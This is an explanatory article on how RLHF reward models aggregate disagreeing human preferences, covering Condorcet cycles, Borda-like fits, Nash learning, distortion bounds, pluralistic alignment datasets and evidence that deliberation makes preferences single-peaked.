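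R beats G 5 to 0 and gets 2 votes against B, so its Borda score is 7. B gets 3 votes in each of its contests, for a score of 6, and G gets 2 votes against B, for a score of 2. A reward model fitted to these comparisons therefore ranks R first. Solving the equations above with G's score set to 0 gives R a score of 1.55 and B 1.24.

| Contest | Raters who prefer the first colour | Fitted model's prediction |
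|---|---|---|
| R against G | 100% | 82% |
| R against B | 40% | 58% |
| B against G | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that most raters prefer R to B, although most prefer B to R. More data from the same raters would not change this. R's lead comes from its comparisons with G, which no rater ranks first. If the developer removed G, B would come first.

Tuning the language model can magnify the error. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues describe, tuning multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(βΔ), where Δ is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the tuning. With β = 10, R's lead of about 0.3 multiplies its odds against B by roughly 20 compared with the starting model.

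The result also depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. Under the relaxed assumption about pairs, R comes first only if G makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn. With one response of each colour, G makes up a third. If the language model instead produces four versions of R, and raters are evenly split between them, G's share falls to a sixth and B comes first. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn about near-duplicates, since language models often express the same answer in many ways.

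Training can find the Condorcet winner when preferences are single-peaked. For the five answers of different lengths, the Borda scores are 13 for C, 12 for D, 11 for B, and 7 each for A and E. The fit ranks C, the Condorcet winner, first, and its only error is to tie A and E, when E beats A by 3 to 2. In general, a Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its Borda score is above average and the fit never ranks it last.

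It's also debatable whether choosing R is a mistake. Every rater ranks R first or second, while two of the five rank B last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours widely acceptable responses over ones with narrower majority support, and that critics think this rewards blandness. A developer who wants a compromise might still prefer R. A choice between R and B is harder to defend if it depends on how many paraphrases of R the developer happened to collect.

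The fit doesn't measure how much raters benefit from a response either. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Training removes this information from the chatbot's answers, although it matters a lot to a minority and only slightly bothers the rest. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

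They also trained reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response.

| Training data | Method | Preferred the harmful response | Matched raters' helpfulness choices |
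|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution of scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each response, and the researchers judged each response by the low end of its range. This penalizes responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. The experiment shows that pooling two standards produces a compromise between them, but other ways of averaging could have produced one too, so it doesn't specifically test the Borda result.

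### When scores depend on features

Real reward models can't give every response an arbitrary score, because they calculate scores from features of the text. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features and each rater also ranks responses by such a sum. They checked two conditions:

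- Pareto optimality: the model's scores satisfy Arrow's unanimity condition.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority relation is a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the model's ranking matches it.

Without the restriction to weighted sums, a Bradley-Terry fit always satisfies Pareto optimality, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a wins every vote that b wins against other responses, and also wins their direct contest. The fit still violates pairwise majority consistency, as the colours show. Ge and colleagues prove that with weighted sums it violates both conditions, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking. The same is true for a wide class of other convex training losses.

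In a version of their example, responses have two features, which we can call detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Two thirds of the raters value detail and warmth equally, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other third want less detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a.

The two rankings are exact opposites, so the best fit spaces the scores evenly, with a as far above b as b is above c. Moving from b to a adds one unit of detail, while moving from c to b adds one unit of detail and one of warmth. These two steps raise the score equally only if the model gives warmth no weight.

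We now add a near-copy of each response, with very slightly less detail. The copy of c, called c′, also gains twice as much warmth as it loses detail. Every rater prefers c′ to c, because the larger group values the added warmth more than the lost detail, and the smaller group prefers less detail. If the changes are small enough, they barely affect the fitted weights, so the model still ignores warmth and scores c above c′.

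This profile is also single-peaked, on the axis a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. Single-peakedness therefore doesn't even ensure that a model of this kind respects a unanimous preference.

Ge and colleagues considered training on the majority's choice for each pair rather than every rater's. This restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality, and they prove that no linear rule of this kind that uses only the majority relation can guarantee Pareto optimality. They designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the response with the most majority wins among those that some set of weights could put in that place. It considers only weights that respect every unanimous preference. The developer must know which response the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, but Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this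 information from a sample.

A more flexible model doesn't fully remove the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that both conditions can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree d. Pareto optimality can also fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, if their parameters are suitably bounded. The polynomial examples need only three raters and two features, but they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. The theorems show that a bad dataset exists for each size of model, but they don't show that real datasets resemble it.

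Hollender and Kraiczy also examined whether different comparison data would help. In their linear example, comparisons between very different responses dominate the fit, so the comparison on which everyone agrees has little influence. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses in every comparison are the same distance apart, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

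### One label per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice if it violates such basic conditions. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair of responses, since a second would double the cost. They assume that every pair gets exactly one label, that different raters may label different pairs, and that the model can again give any response any score.

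Each response then gets either all or none of the votes in a contest, so its Borda score is the number of contests it wins. If the labels make one of m responses a Condorcet winner, it wins m − 1 contests and every other response wins at most m − 2, so the fit ranks it first. If the labels form a complete ranking, the win counts run from m − 1 down to 0 and the fit reproduces the ranking. If three responses form a cycle, each wins one contest and all three get the same score.

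Xiao and colleagues extend this to developers who collect several labels per pair. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice for each pair, training ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In the colour example, B wins two contests, R one and G none, so the trained model ranks them in the majority order, B, R, G.

If an odd number of raters with single-peaked preferences all label every pair, the majority labels form a ranking, and an unrestricted reward model trained on those labels reproduces it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects already reduce their data to majority labels. However, these labels don't distinguish a 51 to 49 majority from a 99 to 1 majority.

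### Coherent labels are not the same as coherent raters

Xiao and colleagues' result for single labels concerns the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may differ from the Condorcet winner of the raters' preferences. Suppose one rater ranks three responses a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c. The first rater labels two pairs, choosing a over b and b over c, and the second labels the third pair, choosing c over a. The recorded labels form a cycle, although both raters are consistent and share an axis.

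If both raters had labelled every pair, b would have beaten c by 2 to 0 and a would have tied with both, so there would have been no cycle. Splitting the pairs between the raters created one, because each label recorded one rater's view as if it were the group's.

The colour example shows how often this can happen. Suppose 40% of a large population rank the colours R, G, B and 60% rank them B, R, G, so B is the Condorcet winner. The table compares several ways of collecting one recorded label for each of the three pairs from randomly chosen raters.

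| Who decides each label | B wins the labels | R wins the labels | Labels form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater for all three pairs | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A different rater for each pair | 36% | 40% | 24% |
| Majority of the same three raters for all pairs | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Majority of three different raters for each pair | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| Majority of 101 different raters for each pair | 96% | 2% | 2% |

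When a different rater labels each pair, R is more likely than B to win in the recorded labels, and almost a quarter of datasets contain a cycle. If the same odd-sized panel labels every pair, there are no cycles, because any such panel from this population has single-peaked preferences. But a small panel can pick the wrong winner, since it may not represent the population.

If one labeler ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels are always coherent, but the Condorcet winner is simply that person's favourite.

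Labels can also form a consistent ranking when the population's majority preferences form a cycle. If the population is split equally between Condorcet's three rankings and a different random rater labels each pair, the labels form a ranking two thirds of the time. A developer who found no cycles in the labels for one prompt would learn little about the population.

The result for single labels is also hard to apply to real reward models, which are useful because they generalize from one prompt to similar ones and so don't treat each pair separately. Suppose 1,000 similar prompts each have a red, a green and a blue answer, and a random rater labels each pair once. Of the labels comparing red with blue, about 400 favour red and about 600 favour blue. A model that gives each colour one score across all these prompts fits the pooled shares again, so it follows the Borda count and ranks red first.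 To avoid this, the developer would have to combine labels by majority vote across similar prompts, which requires deciding in advance which prompts are similar.

### Methods that accept cycles

The methods so far score each response, so they always produce a ranking. Another approach lets the system choose among responses at random when none beats all the others. It uses a maximal lottery, which is a set of probabilities for choosing each response such that no other response, or mix of responses, would win more than half the votes against it on average. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the idea goes back to Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

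Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with two thirds of the votes, and let a mix choose the three responses with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. If the opponent is always a, the mix gains when it chooses c and loses equally when it chooses b, so it does at least as well as its opponent only if p_c ≥ p_b. Against b the condition is p_a ≥ p_c, and against c it is p_b ≥ p_a. All three conditions hold only if each probability is 1/3.

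If the margins differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the earlier example with 23 voters, a beats b by 1 vote, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 7. The lottery therefore chooses a with probability 3/11, b with 7/11 and c with 1/11. Response b gets the highest probability because the only response that beats it, a, loses heavily to c.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it every time. In the colour example it always chooses B, whether or not G is available.

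Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to language models. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the share of raters who prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle. Training then looks for the best strategy in a game between two versions of the language model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) writes the game as

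$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} \ \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_1 \succ y_2)\big]$$

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two versions' probabilities of giving each response, and y₁ and y₂ are responses drawn from them. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning and several of its variants approximate maximal lotteries. They report that, in controlled experiments, their approach followed majority preferences and handled cycles and irrelevant options better than standard RLHF.

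Ordinary reward-model training gives the responses in a symmetric cycle equal scores, so tuning doesn't change how often the model gives each one. If the starting model gave response *a* 90% of the time, the tuned model would too, whereas the exact solution of the Nash game gives each response a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues add that random variation in training would probably give one response a slightly higher score, and tuning would then favour it for no good reason.

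### How reliable is Nash learning?

Liu and colleagues proved in 2025 that, if no contest is tied, Nash learning always returns a Condorcet winner when one exists and mixes responses when none does. They also showed that it never returns a response outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. For example, if a, b and c form a cycle and all three beat d, Nash learning never returns d.

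Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how far these guarantees depend on the payoffs in the game. They replaced the share t of raters who prefer a response with a payoff Ψ(t). Assuming Ψ is continuous and no contest is tied, they found the exact requirements for each guarantee:

| Guarantee | Requirement on the payoff |
|---|---|
| Returns the Condorcet winner if one exists | Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2 |
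| Also mixes responses if there is no winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2 |
| Never leaves the Smith set | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2 |

These requirements matter because a trained preference model only approximates the true shares. To find a Condorcet winner, it has to predict correctly which option the majority prefers in each contest, but it can be wrong about the margin. To stay within the Smith set, its predictions for a against b and for b against a must also add up to 100%. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

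The choice of payoff still affects the probability of each response. If every majority win counts the same regardless of size, the lottery for the 23 voters gives each response a probability of 1/3, instead of 3/11, 7/11 and 1/11. Shi and colleagues show that this all-or-nothing payoff also keeps the system within the Smith set, even though it isn't continuous. Their consistency conditions therefore don't determine how often a system should give each response in a cycle.

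In the colour example, Nash learning returns blue every time, although 40% of raters prefer red to blue, so being able to mix responses does not ensure that the system represents everyone. A developer might instead want the frequency of each response to match raters' preferences. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable payoff can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target, even when the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences correctly.

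A maximal lottery is guaranteed to win at least half the time against any other policy, but no more than that. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that if a system offers k responses for the user to choose from, a suitable policy can guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), which is two thirds for two responses and three quarters for three. Drawing more responses from the maximal lottery doesn't generally achieve this. In the colour example, every draw would be blue, while offering both red and blue would give every rater their favourite.

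## Does a more diverse pool of raters produce less coherent results?

A developer who recruits raters from more countries, professions and political camps will probably see more disagreement, but not necessarily a higher chance of majority cycles. Disagreement can produce a cycle if raters use different axes, but not if they only hold different positions on a shared axis.

### Different peaks or different axes

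Suppose 51 of 100 raters rank three responses a, b, c and the other 49 rank them c, b, a. The two groups disagree about every pair, so every pairwise vote is 51 to 49. Yet both rankings are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, and the majority order is a, b, c. Adding raters who rank b first would not create a cycle in the majority votes either.

A developer can even add disagreement to any pool without changing the result, since raters with exactly opposite rankings cancel out.

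Now suppose a is a one-line answer to a medical question, b is a long answer with a few warnings, and c is a medium-length answer with many warnings. One group of raters judges the answers by caution and another by length:

| | Group 1 (caution) | Group 2 (length) |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | a, b, c | c, a, b |
| One rater | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| Axis that fits | a, b, c | a, c, b |
| Majority order | a, b, c | c, a, b |

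Each group is single-peaked on its own axis and has a coherent majority order. But if the developer pools the six raters, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 4 to 2. Nobody in group 1 ranks b last and nobody in group 2 ranks c last, but in the pool every response comes last for someone.

The cycle also depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If we enlarge either group while keeping the proportions within it the same, the cycle persists until one group is three times as large as the other. At exactly that ratio one of the votes is tied, and beyond it the majority order is the larger group's order. A developer who reweights a sample to match the population could therefore create a cycle or remove one, though in this example the cycle disappears because one group outvotes the other.

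Raters who use different axes don't always produce a cycle. Condorcet's pattern needs three different rankings, so it can't arise when raters split into two factions that are each unanimous. The larger faction then wins every vote, however little the two have in common.

### How much diversity can a restricted domain hold?

To compare the diversity of restricted domains, we need more than a count of disagreements. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores* (Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues, 2025) counts the swaps of neighbouring responses needed to reduce a pool to at most k different rankings. A pool is diverse if this number stays high as k grows, because the rankings then don't fall into a few clusters.

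The measure distinguishes the divided pool from Condorcet's. We could make the divided pool unanimous by changing 49 rankings from c, b, a to a, b, c, which takes three swaps each.

| Pool | Swaps per rater to leave one ranking | To leave two | To leave three | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 raters a, b, c and 49 raters c, b, a | 1.47 | 0 | 0 | Coherent |
| Equal thirds a, b, c; b, c, a; c, a, b | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | Cycle |

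The first pool is further from unanimity, but it contains only two opinions. Faliszewski and colleagues build on earlier work that treats a large drop between the first two scores as a sign of polarization. That work also criticizes several older measures for not distinguishing polarization from diversity.

Faliszewski and colleagues scored each domain as if it were a pool with one rater for every permitted ranking. They used eight responses and ranked the domains from most to least diverse. Domains in the same row are tied.

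| Domain | Permitted rankings | Guarantee with an odd number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Group-separable, "caterpillar" type | 128 | Transitive |
| Euclidean in three dimensions | 2,311 | None |
| Euclidean in two dimensions; single-peaked on a circle | 351; 512 | None for either |
| Single-peaked on a tree forked at both ends; group-separable, balanced type | 496; 128 | Condorcet winner only; transitive |
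| Single-peaked on a line | 128 | Transitive |
| Single-crossing; Euclidean on a line | 29; 29 | Transitive for both |

The most diverse domain, the caterpillar domain, guarantees a coherent majority, although it permits far fewer rankings than the less diverse three-dimensional domain. In a caterpillar domain, every rater takes the responses in the same fixed order and puts each one in either the highest or the lowest place still open. Every rater therefore ranks the first response above all the others or below all of them, so one majority vote decides its place. The same applies to the second response among those that remain, and so on. Raters can disagree about every one of these placements without causing a cycle.

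Single-peaked preferences on a line are less diverse because the axis creates some agreement. When three responses lie on the axis in the order a, b, c, three of the four permitted rankings put b above a, and three put b above c. Making the four rankings identical takes an average of one swap per ranking. The four caterpillar rankings (a, b, c; a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, b, a) split evenly on every pair, so making them identical takes an average of 1.5 swaps.

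A pool can be very diverse and still be safe from cycles if the diversity has the right structure. The scores describe the rankings a domain permits, but real raters might use only a few of those rankings or might not fit any of these domains. The researchers also used an approximate search to compute the scores.

### What do raters of AI responses disagree about?

PRISM is the best-known attempt to collect diverse preferences. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and included samples matched to the UK and US censuses. The conversations focused on values and controversial topics, where its creators expected people to disagree, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

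PRISM can't show whether this diversity causes majority cycles, because each conversation had only one participant, so no two people rated the same responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026), whose aim was to compare pools of annotators, had to leave PRISM out for this reason. It also left out HelpSteer2, which publishes combined scores without saying who gave them. Other datasets record who gave each judgment but don't have annotators rank several responses to a prompt. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists D3CODE, for example, in which annotators from 21 countries judged whether language was offensive.

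Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a speech, and chose one of four responses to each. Three of the responses varied along one dimension of values, with one at each end and a balanced one in between. The fourth was a language model's default answer.

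Most prompts used one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's choices on each dimension. In every country most people were near the middle, but many fell into each of the four combinations of these values, so someone who preferred secular responses might prefer responses that emphasized either security or self-expression. The countries hardly differed on these two dimensions.

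This suggests that disagreement across prompts has at least two dimensions, but some of the spread is probably noise. If the prompts were divided evenly, each person's score on a dimension was based on at most about seven choices, because the analysis excluded choices of the default answer. If people had chosen at random, their scores would also centre on the middle and fall into all four combinations.

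Raters' preferences can vary along two dimensions across prompts without producing a majority cycle within any one prompt. The three responses to each prompt had their own axis, and if people's preferences were single-peaked on it, the median choice would be the Condorcet winner. We can't tell from the survey whether they were, because it recorded only favourites. Someone whose favourite is the traditional response might still prefer the secular one to the balanced one, which would violate single-peakedness.

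Zhang and colleagues then collected a dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 choices by 3,603 people in the same five countries. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. This overlap makes it much better than PRISM for studying disagreement, but people again chose one favourite from four responses. How they would rank the other three is unknown, so a developer can't check the majority relation for cycles.

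The responses that raters choose between matter as much as the raters. When people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every answer is secular, their choices won't show this difference. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from models in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets across models contained an answer with traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

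A diverse pool of raters can look coherent because the developer never showed them the responses on which they disagree. More varied responses reveal the disagreement, but they may also differ along several axes at once.

### Cycles among images and videos

Researchers have counted cycles in ratings of AI-generated images and videos, where several people ranked the same options. In Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues' *TASTE* (2026), ten professional designers from eight countries judged graphic designs by four image models. Two panels of five compared all six pairs of the four images for a prompt. They used nine criteria, including typography, colour harmony and overall preference, with 80 prompts for each.

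The majority's preferences formed a cycle in 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. Five raters ranking four images at random would produce a cycle 21% of the time. Individual inconsistency can't explain the cycles, because the researchers found none within any single designer's comparisons.

If mixing several standards causes cycles, judgments of overall preference should form cycles more often than judgments on a single criterion. The rate was 15% for overall preference and averaged 11% for the seven narrower criteria, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Cycles also remained when raters were given a single criterion. Designers judging colour harmony may not place the images on a common line, and with five raters some cycles will arise by chance.

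More agreement didn't always mean fewer cycles either. Zhu and colleagues drew groups of the same size from two older datasets, one on films and one on sushi. People agreed more about films, yet the film rankings had more cycles (14.6% against 10.7%). This comparison is rough, since turning 1-to-5 film ratings into strict rankings means breaking many ties.

The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common order, plus individual noise, and don't form factions. They reason that factions would push the cycle rate above 21%. Some factions would, such as three equal ones with Condorcet's rankings, but two opposed blocs never produce cycles. If four designers shared a ranking and the fifth held its reverse, there would be no cycles, and the average correlation between pairs of designers would be 0.2, which is within the observed range. Each panel did have one designer who disagreed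 with the rest more than anyone else did. The low cycle rate is good evidence against random rankings but weaker evidence against factions.

*TasteRoute* (2026) reports a similar figure for AI-generated videos. In 7% of sets, three annotators found every video acceptable but each had a different favourite, and their majority preferences formed a cycle. Three raters who rank three videos at random produce a cycle 5.6% of the time, and cycles are more common in larger sets, so chance could account for much of the 7%. Of the 16 prompt features the study tested, only requests for cartoons or 3D measurably affected how often annotators agreed, so a developer couldn't have predicted most of the disagreement from the prompt.

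### Do pluralist approaches avoid the need for a collective ranking?

Some researchers think an AI system shouldn't give everyone the response that wins a collective vote. Zhang and colleagues list several alternatives under the name pluralistic alignment. These alternatives differ in how much people still have to decide collectively.

A system could cover several views in one response, for example by mentioning both religious and secular sources of comfort to the person struggling with a loss. Suppose Condorcet's three raters all rank such a combined response, d, second. It beats a, b and c by 2 to 1 each, although it is nobody's favourite and the cycle among the other three remains. But if the raters find d vague and all rank it last, there is still no winner.

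This approach needs a collective winner rather than a full ranking. Someone must still decide which views to include, how much space each gets and which comes first, and raters can disagree about those choices too. We can't tell from the survey by Zhang and colleagues how popular compromises are, because someone who alternated between the two extremes got the same average score as someone who always chose the balanced response.

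A second possibility is to choose responses at random, with probabilities that reflect people's preferences, which requires no ranking. A developer can match the probabilities to the share of raters who like each response best, or use a maximal lottery, which needs only the majority margins. But the probabilities are still a collective decision, and the system may give people responses that suit someone else. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. The average user gets 1/2 whatever the probabilities are, while matching the response to each user's type would give everyone 1.

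Personalised models aim to give each user the response that they would rank first, which removes the need to combine different people's preferences into a collective ranking. But it is difficult to learn what each person wants. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, gained almost nothing from personal weights on Community Alignment.

Uniform training responses make values harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each end of their two value dimensions, using a language model in place of human raters. With PRISM's original responses, the fine-tuned models beat the starting model only about half the time. With deliberately varied responses, they won around 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same language model chose the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that real users would be happier with models trained on varied responses.

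Even in a fully personalised system, the developer has to make some decisions for all users, such as what a new user sees first and which requests the system refuses. If people care about what the system tells others, their preferences conflict again.

Separate models for different groups still require a collective choice within each group. In the six-rater example, a model for group 1 would give response a, and a model for group 2 would give c. Each group can make a consistent choice because its raters share an axis. If the developer instead split the same raters so that each half had one rater with each of Condorcet's rankings, both halves would have a cycle. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people differed much more within countries than between them, so separate national models would have left most of that disagreement in place.

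### When a coherent result serves a minority badly

Coherence doesn't guarantee that the outcome benefits people much, because a majority vote ignores how strongly each person feels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response. A training method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means users may get only a fifth of the possible average benefit.

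Their model assumes that a user prefers x to y with the Bradley-Terry probability, where the difference in benefit is multiplied by a number β. Users nearly always choose the response that is better for them when β is large, but often choose the other one when β is small, especially if the two benefit them about equally.

Some noise is useful because it shows how strongly a user prefers a response. With β = 10, a user who gains 1 from a response chooses it almost every time, while a user who gains 0.01 chooses it only 52.5% of the time. A developer who sees many choices by the same person could tell these two users apart, but developers usually pool single choices from many people.

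Suppose 4.8% of users get a benefit of 1 from response a and nothing from any other. The rest get nothing from a and 0.01 from every other response. When a is one of the two options, the minority always chooses it and the rest choose the other response 52.5% of the time, so every comparison splits evenly. Yet the average benefit of a is 0.048, about five times that of any other response. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can find a, because the data look the same whichever response the minority favors.

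If the minority were slightly smaller, response a would lose every contest. With only a and one other response, the majority relation would be perfectly coherent but would rank a last, even though a has five times the average benefit.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

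when there are many responses. Nash learning achieves exactly this bound. For RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, they prove only that the distortion is at most the square of this number.

| β | Best possible guarantee, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's actual distortion may be lower than the values in the last column, but for large β it is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible distortion. These are worst cases over all populations, so they don't predict the loss in a typical population.

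Keeping the system close to its starting model, as developers usually do, leaves the guarantee for Nash learning unchanged but can make RLHF much worse. In one constructed example, most users like response c best, get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Nearly all the comparisons involve c, and the minority's votes let b do slightly better than a against c, so the reward model scores b above a. The starting model almost never produces c, and training can't move the model far enough to change that. Training therefore shifts the model towards b, which is worth nothing to almost everyone.

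A good average can also hide a poor result for a particular group. Brodkey and colleagues designed a training method that applies the same bound on distortion to every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap and each user makes only one comparison. Distortion here compares what a group receives with what it would receive under the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the system is free to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

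Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and used the remaining ratings to measure the benefit. The worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the worst-case bound is no better than the one for the whole population.

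## Can discussion bring raters closer to single-peakedness?

When one group of raters judges medical answers by caution and another judges them by length, pooling their judgments can create a majority cycle. Some political theorists have suggested that people should talk before they vote. They think discussion can settle what the disagreement is about, though they don't expect it to make everyone agree.

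John Dryzek and Christian List made this argument in 2003, relying on a distinction List had drawn the year before. People are in substantive agreement if they rank the options the same way. They are in meta-agreement if they agree on which dimension a question is about, whether or not they agree on the answer.

### From discussion to a shared axis

List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, divides the hypothesis into three steps:

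1. Discussion leads people to see the decision in terms of one issue, such as cost against the environment.
2. They agree on where each option falls along that issue.
3. Each person chooses a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it.

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with energy policy. People learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Someone who cares most about the environment then ranks the options wind, gas, coal, and someone who cares most about cost ranks them coal, gas, wind. These two people disagree about every pair of options, but their preferences are single-peaked on the same axis.

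Any of the steps can fail. For instance, raters who rank a half-answer to the medical question last may complete the first two steps but not the third.

Discussion could also produce single-peaked preferences without meta-agreement. List and colleagues suggest that people may copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. If the politicians' rankings share an axis, their followers' rankings will too, even if they have never thought about that axis. Raters could similarly copy a confident colleague.

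### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the hypothesis with Deliberative Polls, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to a weekend of discussion. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question panels of competing experts. At the end, they answer the interview questions again.

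The data came from nine polls covering 13 issues, and participants ranked three to five options on each issue. Six of the polls were for Texas electricity companies, whose initials appear in the table. For each issue, List and colleagues found the axis that fitted the most participants' rankings and recorded the share of participants whose rankings fitted it, before and after the discussion.

| Issue | Salience | Options | Before | After | Change in points |
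|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policies, SWEPCO | Low | 4 | 40.5% | 55.6% | +15.1 |
| Electricity policies, CPL | Low | 4 | 38.9% | 51.9% | +13.0 |
| Electricity policies, WTU | Low | 4 | 37.4% | 49.6% | +12.2 |
| Electricity policies, Entergy | Low | 4 | 64.0% | 69.1% | +5.1 |
| Electricity policies, HL&P | Low | 4 | 52.1% | 67.7% | +15.6 |
| Electricity policies, SPS | Low | 4 | 55.9% | 64.9% | +9.0 |
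| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | Low | 4 | 51.5% | 80.3% | +28.8 |
| Electricity goals, SWEPCO | Moderate | 5 | 23.7% | 36.2% | +12.5 |
| Electricity goals, CPL | Moderate | 4 | 44.4% | 57.9% | +13.5 |
| Electricity goals, WTU | Moderate | 5 | 24.3% | 33.0% | +8.7 |
| Airport service, New Haven | High | 3 | 77.3% | 81.1% | +3.8 |
| Head of state, Australia | High | 3 | 82.8% | 77.6% | −5.2 |
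| Future of the monarchy, Britain | High | 3 | 65.1% | 64.7% | −0.4 |

The share rose by 10.1 percentage points on average. The average rise was 14.1 points for issues that had received little public attention and 11.6 points for moderately salient ones, but the share fell by an average of 0.6 points for the most salient issues. List and colleagues had expected this pattern because people have already discussed prominent issues and so have less to gain from a weekend of discussion.

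The number of options complicates the comparison. With three options, some axis always fits at least two thirds of strict rankings, so the share has less room to rise. List and colleagues tried to correct for this by measuring how far each share had moved from its minimum towards 100%, and the pattern remained. But every high-salience issue had three options and every other issue had more, so we can't fully separate the effect of salience from that of the number of options with these data.

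The increases did not come from people agreeing on a favourite. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results, which gives 1 if everybody has the same favourite. This index rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In the New Haven discussion of revenue sharing, it went from 0.32 to 0.31, while the share of people whose rankings fitted one axis rose from 52% to 80%.

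### Participants who ended up knowing more

For ten of the issues, List and colleagues could also divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share who fitted an axis rose by an average of 14.7 points among those who knew more and 5.2 points among those who knew less. The better-informed group had the larger increase on all ten issues.

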